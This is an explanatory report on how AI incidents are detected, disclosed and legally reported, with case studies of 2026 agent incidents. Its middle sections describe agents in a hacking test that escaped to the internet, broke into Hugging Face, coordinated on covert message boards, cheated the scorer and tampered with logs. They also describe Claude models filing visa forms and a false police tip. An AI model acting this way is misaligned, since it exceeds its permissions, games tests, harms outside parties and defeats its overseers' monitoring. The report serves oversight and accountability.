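| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check that the monitors work and secure them |
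| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The technical controls restrict what an agent can reach and let staff stop it quickly. To prepare, an organisation should decide what counts as an incident or near miss and how to score its severity. It should also run drills, work with independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two laboratories could give the same event quite different ratings.

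The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. This scope leaves out most of the products people use every day.

Like the benefits chatbot's wrong answers, the GPT-4o update would not count as a control incident. The model stayed within the limits OpenAI had set on its task, and training had rewarded it for pleasing people. The update was also not a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies describe as one that targets a computer system or its information. OpenAI could still have used several of the practices, such as keeping evidence and coordinating with affected parties, but it would have had to adapt them to a product failing in ordinary conversation.

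### Where guidance is still missing

NIST has begun to consider that kind of failure. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm.

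They planned separate work on each category. For misuse and malfunction, NIST would concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. A chatbot that encourages suicide might fall within that scope. It is less clear whether a chatbot that gives out an outdated income limit would, even if many families lost money.

NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of the report, lists the main areas that need more work:

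- updating SP 800-61, the general guideline on incident response
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for

CoSAI's framework fills some of these gaps, especially on evidence, but it is mainly a guide for security teams. Its list of incident types includes bias, declining accuracy and harmful answers, and it tells companies to prepare a "playbook" (step-by-step instructions) for problems such as bias. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks.

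Hengesbaugh thinks few organisations have updated their response plans for AI, though the article gives no figures. Many organisations in the AI Index survey rated their own responses poorly. Hengesbaugh advises adding AI procedures to an existing plan instead of writing a separate one, because staff already know the existing plan and AI incidents often overlap with security and privacy problems. This is sensible for a large company, but a security team tends to ask first whether someone has attacked the system. CoSAI's triage instructions tell staff to check whether odd behaviour "constitutes a security incident". If the benefits office followed them literally, it could close the adviser's complaint on the first day, since nobody had attacked the chatbot.

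The division of responsibility is just as unsettled. CoSAI makes model developers responsible for a model's basic safety, and makes the companies that build on the model and the organisations that use it responsible for detecting incidents. Under that arrangement, if the benefits chatbot began to flatter claimants after a model update, the firm and the office would have to notice the change, but only the laboratory could trace it to the model's training.

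## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which AI agents interfered with outside organisations during training or tests. Customers complained when ChatGPT flattered them and when Codex deleted their files, but a model in training or testing has no customers, so its developer has to notice any harm itself or hear about it from someone outside the company. The 2026 cases show how two of the largest laboratories deal with harm that happens before release.

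The tests that laboratories run to find dangers before release can be riskier than the finished product. To measure how well a model can hack, OpenAI runs it without some of the safeguards its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software in place, a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during a hacking test called ExploitGym.

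### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, to look for the answers. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached the internet through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private collections of code.

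OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour since May. That month, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, and left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

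On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

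OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet an internal team had seen it in late May, and the on-call responders had seen it eight days before the leaders began their own investigation. Without that information, the leaders thought the problem was a hacked server and repaired it. The company then resumed testing a model that had trained during the weeks when the message board existed.

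Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

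OpenAI therefore moved quickly once it understood what had happened. But if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, that alarm might never have gone off. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, considers it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might well have linked the attack to OpenAI first.

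OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and most coding agents inside the company, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made this estimate after using lessons from the breach to help its monitoring recognise this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how well the software would catch a problem that nobody has seen before.

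### What the inquiries covered

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, after asking the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. The report covers what the agents did from May onwards, why their training may have encouraged it, and how OpenAI planned to prevent it from happening again.

One likely cause was that some tasks seemed impossible and the agents rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the breach. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI has since begun to train models to stop safely or ask for help when they meet a broken task. This is more specific than telling models not to hack, but the company will also need to check that they don't start giving up on tasks that are merely hard.

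A second inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Investigators therefore can't assume that records an agent could reach are complete.

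The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could remove information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. A commenter on the report's LessWrong forum page objected that the investigators had analysed the agents' records using one of the AI models involved in the breach. Three people could hardly have read the work of 1,200 agents in six days without AI, but a model willing to cover for other agents could have misled them.

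Neither inquiry explains why the sighting in late May and the alert on 27 June did not lead OpenAI to stop. The outside investigators set out to understand how the models behaved rather than why staff made their decisions, and Redwood Research's web version lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. In August it was still reviewing how it handles such signs during training and testing.

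### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents were also using a public website as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they took over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. From 24 May, they posted there roughly 17,000 times under thousands of names, and about 1,000 times on other sites. Their timed tasks involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to pass each other answers.

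A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site. The posts stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found the wiki and stopped the agents, although the network addresses do not show who or how much they understood.

OpenAI did not tell the public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history and published them on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, as a research question, and normally described it in research publications, including the system cards that accompany new models. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because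 it affected the security of two companies. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already written about.

This account of how the company was organised is believable, but it is a weak reason for silence. A wiki moderator who reads a general description of a behaviour in a system card still can't tell who is filling the site with posts. In September, OpenAI was still notifying outside parties affected by its models in ways it considered less significant.

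OpenAI may also have kept quiet because it was already dealing with another scandal. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Both explanations could be right, since a company in the middle of one scandal has little incentive to question a policy that lets it keep quiet about another. The Next Web also points out that the wiki incident did not clearly fit the reporting categories in the European code of practice that OpenAI had signed.

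The silence may also have mattered inside OpenAI. Whoever visited the wiki on 21 June could see agents from separate sessions sharing answers on a site the agents had taken over. Six days later, the on-call staff saw agents sharing information on the package server and let the test continue. If the staff had known about the wiki, they might have recognised a pattern.

### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

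On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on things its Claude models had done without permission. It sorted them into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round a browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

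The forms included the 20 visa applications that a model sent to the State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August. If Anthropic had caught the May application and fixed the test, it could probably have prevented the August applications.

In the homicide case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic.

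The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes a police statement that called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police also said that their own safeguards had limited the effect, but that this did not make the event less serious. The AI Incident Database would probably count the event as near harm, because a filter unrelated to Claude stopped the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent time on an invented lead, and a victim's family might have heard that there was a new witness.

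### How long each case took

| Case | Began | Developer noticed | Those affected learned of the developer's role | Became public | Days from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July (link to Hugging Face: 20 July) | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | 5 (OpenAI's role: 10) |
| Wiki posts | 24 May | Probably by 21 June | No confirmed date | 4 September | 103 |
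| Visa applications | May | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | At least 131 |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 |

The police learned about the tip after 81 days. Anthropic was unaware of it for the first 72, then took nine more to tell them. Nine days is not long for a company to work out what its model did and whom to contact, but phoning the police on the day it found out would have taken little effort.

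In the wiki case, most of the delay probably came after detection. If OpenAI found the posts during the visit on 21 June, detection took at most 28 days, and OpenAI then said nothing publicly for another 75. In the Hugging Face case, the delay came before the alarm. Nearly eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the alarm on 19 July, but OpenAI notified the company a day after the alarm and the public a day later. A rule requiring reports within a few days of discovery would have made a large difference only in the wiki case.

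Detection may take so long because the laboratories keep huge numbers of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests before disclosing in July three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online.

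That search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August, at least six months after it happened, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Anthropic announced that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip from July. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in. The search may not have covered the transcript, or the reviewing model may have ignored a false form while looking for hacking. Either way, a clean result from even a very large search applies only to the kind of harm the company was looking for.

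### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for deciding what to disclose. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve outside organisations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

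If OpenAI had followed the two targets, started counting on 21 June and needed only a minor investigation, it would have published its findings on the wiki case around 8 July, three days before agents began to compromise Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI might have put the case on the slower track because the wiki belonged to someone else, and it might do the same with a case like the Hugging Face breach. The shortest deadlines therefore apply mostly to events inside OpenAI, although the company can issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details.

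OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. One described models uploading a task image and other data to public file-hosting services in October and January without asking the user. Another described the message board on the package server. OpenAI says it had observed all the behaviour in the previous six months. If so, the company took at least four months to notice the October upload, and the new targets would not have shortened that delay.

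Changes to how OpenAI responds to alarms may help more. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which the new rule would not allow after such an alert. But somebody still has to decide which alerts are severe, and an alert about agents probing a network during a hacking test might not have qualified.

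Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also do some things better internally. The events of June support the experts at least in part, since responders needed no new theory of AI behaviour to see that agents were using a server for an unintended purpose.

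Anthropic shut down the automated process that had produced the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This is a stronger measure than a promise to report sooner, because a model that is offline cannot send a tip to the police. However, tests without live websites show less about how an agent will behave on them after release. Anthropic also has to make sure that the connection is really off, because Claude was supposed to be offline in the four break-ins Anthropic had already disclosed.

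## How much do leading developers publish about harms from their products?

Large developers publish a lot about their products, including test results, safety policies and accounts of the criminals they have caught, but few regular counts of harm that use the same method each time. OpenAI and Anthropic described the agent incidents of 2026 case by case, but readers would need regular counts to tell whether a product such as ChatGPT or Claude hurts more people this year than last. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, an April 2026 review of 13 developers, concludes that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

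### Reports on misuse

Some of the reports that developers publish most regularly are about people who misuse AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, OpenAI's reports describe groups that used its models for phishing, malware and influence campaigns, and give figures for the accounts it banned. Anthropic also publishes statistics on banned accounts, appeals, and reports of child sexual abuse material.

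*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, software for electronic warfare in China, and guidance software for conventional weapons in Yemen. Anthropic publishes such cases to help governments, security teams and rival developers recognise similar threats.

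Misuse reports describe wrongdoing by users that the developer has caught. Companies have less reason to publicise the harm their products do to people who follow the rules. A misuse report would not include a person who became delusional because of ChatGPT's flattery, or a claimant misled by the benefits chatbot. Figures for banned accounts are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

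OpenAI's new reports on misaligned models come closer to a record of harm. OpenAI plans to publish them regularly, according to KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The first six cases included models that hid mistakes and made up data, Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. But the reports start from what a model did, so OpenAI could describe made-up data without finding out whether anyone had relied on it.

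### Reviews of what companies publish

Partnership on AI's report is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote it, read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The developers they cover include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not xAI. Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that Pratt and Tanjaya divided four broad practices into 19 activities. They then rated the progress that the leading companies and the rest made between 2025 and 2026.

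| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate (the summary gives both) |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and violations of company policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share users' feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The gaps that Partnership on AI identifies are more informative than the ratings, because a company that used to publish nothing about incidents could make moderate progress and still publish very little. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but outsiders don't know how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers voluntarily report security incidents but overlook broader harm to users and society, and they put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety problems. They have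 published research on the risk to entry-level jobs, but none on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains.

The Future of Life Institute compares companies one by one. In November 2025 it looked for any published framework for reporting serious incidents, along with promises to notify governments and public reports on misuse. It found the following at five large developers:

| Company | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Promise to notify a government | Public reports on misuse |
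|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Will tell the US government if a model needs more than its second level of protection | Two in 2025, plus statistics |
| OpenAI | None found | None found | Eight from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None found | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety | One, in January 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None found | For its social platforms, not its most advanced models |
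| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

A company marked "None found" may still have a procedure. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had formal response plans, staff on call and thresholds for escalating a problem. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had held an emergency drill in the past year. Both companies may handle incidents well, but outsiders can't tell whether they have broken their rules for reporting incidents if those rules aren't published.

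Companies also share some information only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and the institute could not establish how the companies use it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) kept its indicator on serious incident reporting and added one on how companies respond to harms that their systems cause or allegedly cause. Seven experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six a D+ or lower. For current harms, the area that includes the new indicator, Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI and Mistral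 failed.

Readers can't tell how much incident reporting contributed to these grades, including Anthropic's B+. It is one of ten indicators under information sharing, and others include whether a company publishes its system prompts or has endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

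A third review, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and what happens after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when the index added items on usage data and monitoring. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their main models after release, and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

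Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves. The change of items could easily explain the small losses at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6), but OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

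The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training. It did not give them in 2025, although it was still one of the top three companies.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can meet almost all of the index's criteria. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than those that sell to consumers. About a third of the criteria concern data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, so even IBM's score reflects what it discloses about making its models more than what it discloses about the people they have harmed.

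Stanford HAI notes that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but few publish results from responsible AI tests, which cover areas such as safety and fairness.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws on voluntary reports from 20 organisations that answered a questionnaire from the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of large economies. They described their approaches to subjects such as identifying risks, governance and labelling AI-generated content. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, adds that participants found the exercise useful internally, for example because it helped departments coordinate. But a company can describe a good complaints process without disclosing how many complaints it received.

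### What companies tell investors

Companies also disclose AI risks in their financial and sustainability reports. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) finds that companies are disclosing more but the quality varies. Formal reports often lack numbers and do not cover the risks of specific AI systems.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

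Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these warnings match the harm that AI systems do. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Two language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare what a company told investors before and after the incident.

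| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has warned in its filings about some types of harm from its products but not others. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings before and after the incident warned about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings did not warn about.

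Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security flaws. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news. The gap also appears within single companies. Before the incidents happened, for example, Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

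To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had given an earlier warning for an average of 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

A company can satisfy this test with a vague warning. Nearly half of the matches that the researchers judged valid rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. For example, a filing that warns of "inaccurate output" can match many different chatbot errors without describing any of them. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

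The most encouraging result is that the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies now warn about many more kinds of harm, but they still rarely acknowledge that a particular harm has happened. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks after an incident without mentioning that the risk had already become real.

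The disclosure rules protect investors, so even the unmatched half does not show that companies broke the law. The Turkish news sites lost readers, but Alphabet may have lost too little money for its shareholders to care. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should also disclose harm to other people, whether or not it costs the company anything. They also suggest that regulators could fine companies for such harm, which would give the companies a financial reason to disclose it.

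Companies that supplied a system had disclosed the relevant risk before 58% of their incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's. This may be because companies using someone else's system know less about how it could fail, or because they rely on a general warning about defective products.

The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, which leaves a large gap. It omits OpenAI, which filed nothing during the period, even though the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It also omits Anthropic. The databases depend on news coverage, so the comparison leaves out harm that no reporter noticed.

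### What outsiders learn from private access

An outside reviewer can learn more if the company shares unpublished material. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

The clearest test of what private access adds came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a public version, released in August, and a fuller internal one. In the public version, Anthropic disclosed that software meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations for about 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic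 harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that second claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

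Someone who read only the public version could not have learned this. The omitted examples changed the reviewers' view of how well Anthropic would notice a problem, which matters to anyone relying on the company's other assurances.

The review was still limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic had the right to remove any part of their review or block it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which affected its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may write more cautiously.

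In November METR published two reviews based on much wider access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI had sped up that research at Anthropic.

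In the second review, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. It said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from it, and readers have no way to check.

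Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes, as when Anthropic found a fourth break-in it had missed. But these reviews are about catastrophic risk, so they would not show how often Claude gives bad medical advice.

### Documents and conduct

Critics can object that most of these reviews measure what companies write rather than what they do. For example, OpenAI received a B- for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, ten days after OpenAI's agents began posting on the German wiki. Graders who relied on public documents and a company survey could not have taken that episode into account.

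Scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into the scoring process. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the others. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct.

A company can get bad press for being open. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological weapons filters, which led to an embarrassing headline that a company that kept quiet about the same gap would have avoided. Ranking companies by how few problems they admit would therefore favor those that disclose less.

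The objection limits what the reviews can prove, but they are still useful because they measure fairly directly what a customer, researcher or voter can find out. The investor study also compares companies' statements with events that other people recorded. A company therefore cannot improve its result just by publishing a longer safety policy, although it can by adding vague warnings.

Some of the reasons companies withhold information are good. Anthropic described the material it removed from METR's review as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Anthropic also had good reason not to name the organisations in its October report on unauthorised actions. Detailed reports about chatbot users could reveal their health problems or family troubles.

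These are much stronger reasons for removing details than for withholding totals. A yearly table of confirmed incidents, sorted by type, severity and time to detection, would not reveal anyone's conversations or any training methods. But a company that looks harder for harm will report more of it, a problem it could reduce by also publishing how many conversations it checked and how. A company facing lawsuits may also worry that the totals will be used in court.

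*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, that developers give fuller reports privately to regulators or independent evaluators such as METR. It also points out that companies that report only when they release a model may leave out models they use only for research, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Regular reports on all internal use would cover those models, but companies would have to set up a new routine to produce them.

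Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure, which it does not consider a substitute for informing the public. A regulator who receives a confidential report can order a developer to fix a fault, but a benefits office choosing a chatbot will never see that report and may buy a product with the same fault.

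## Which incidents must be reported by law, and how fast?

As of early December 2026, the European Union, California and China require some AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

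| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; for companies that signed the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | The authority of the country where the incident happened |
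| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
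| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China, rules on generative AI and deep synthesis | Providers of these services | Unlawful content and misuse by users | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments |
| US federal task force (a demand, not a law) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials |

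The deadlines look very different, but each applies only if an event meets that rule's definition of an incident, and most of the events described so far would not.

### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could cause large-scale damage. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

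The Act does not say how many days make an "undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, sets limits that depend on the kind of harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web. The Future of Life Institute says that after the first report, the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in them, and provide a root-cause analysis. It must keep the records for at least five years.

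Signatories must also look for incidents by following news reports, research and incident databases, and by giving users, downstream developers and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Without this duty, a company could put off its reporting deadline by not looking, because the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident.

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at another company may cause none of these, so the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches appears to go beyond the Act.

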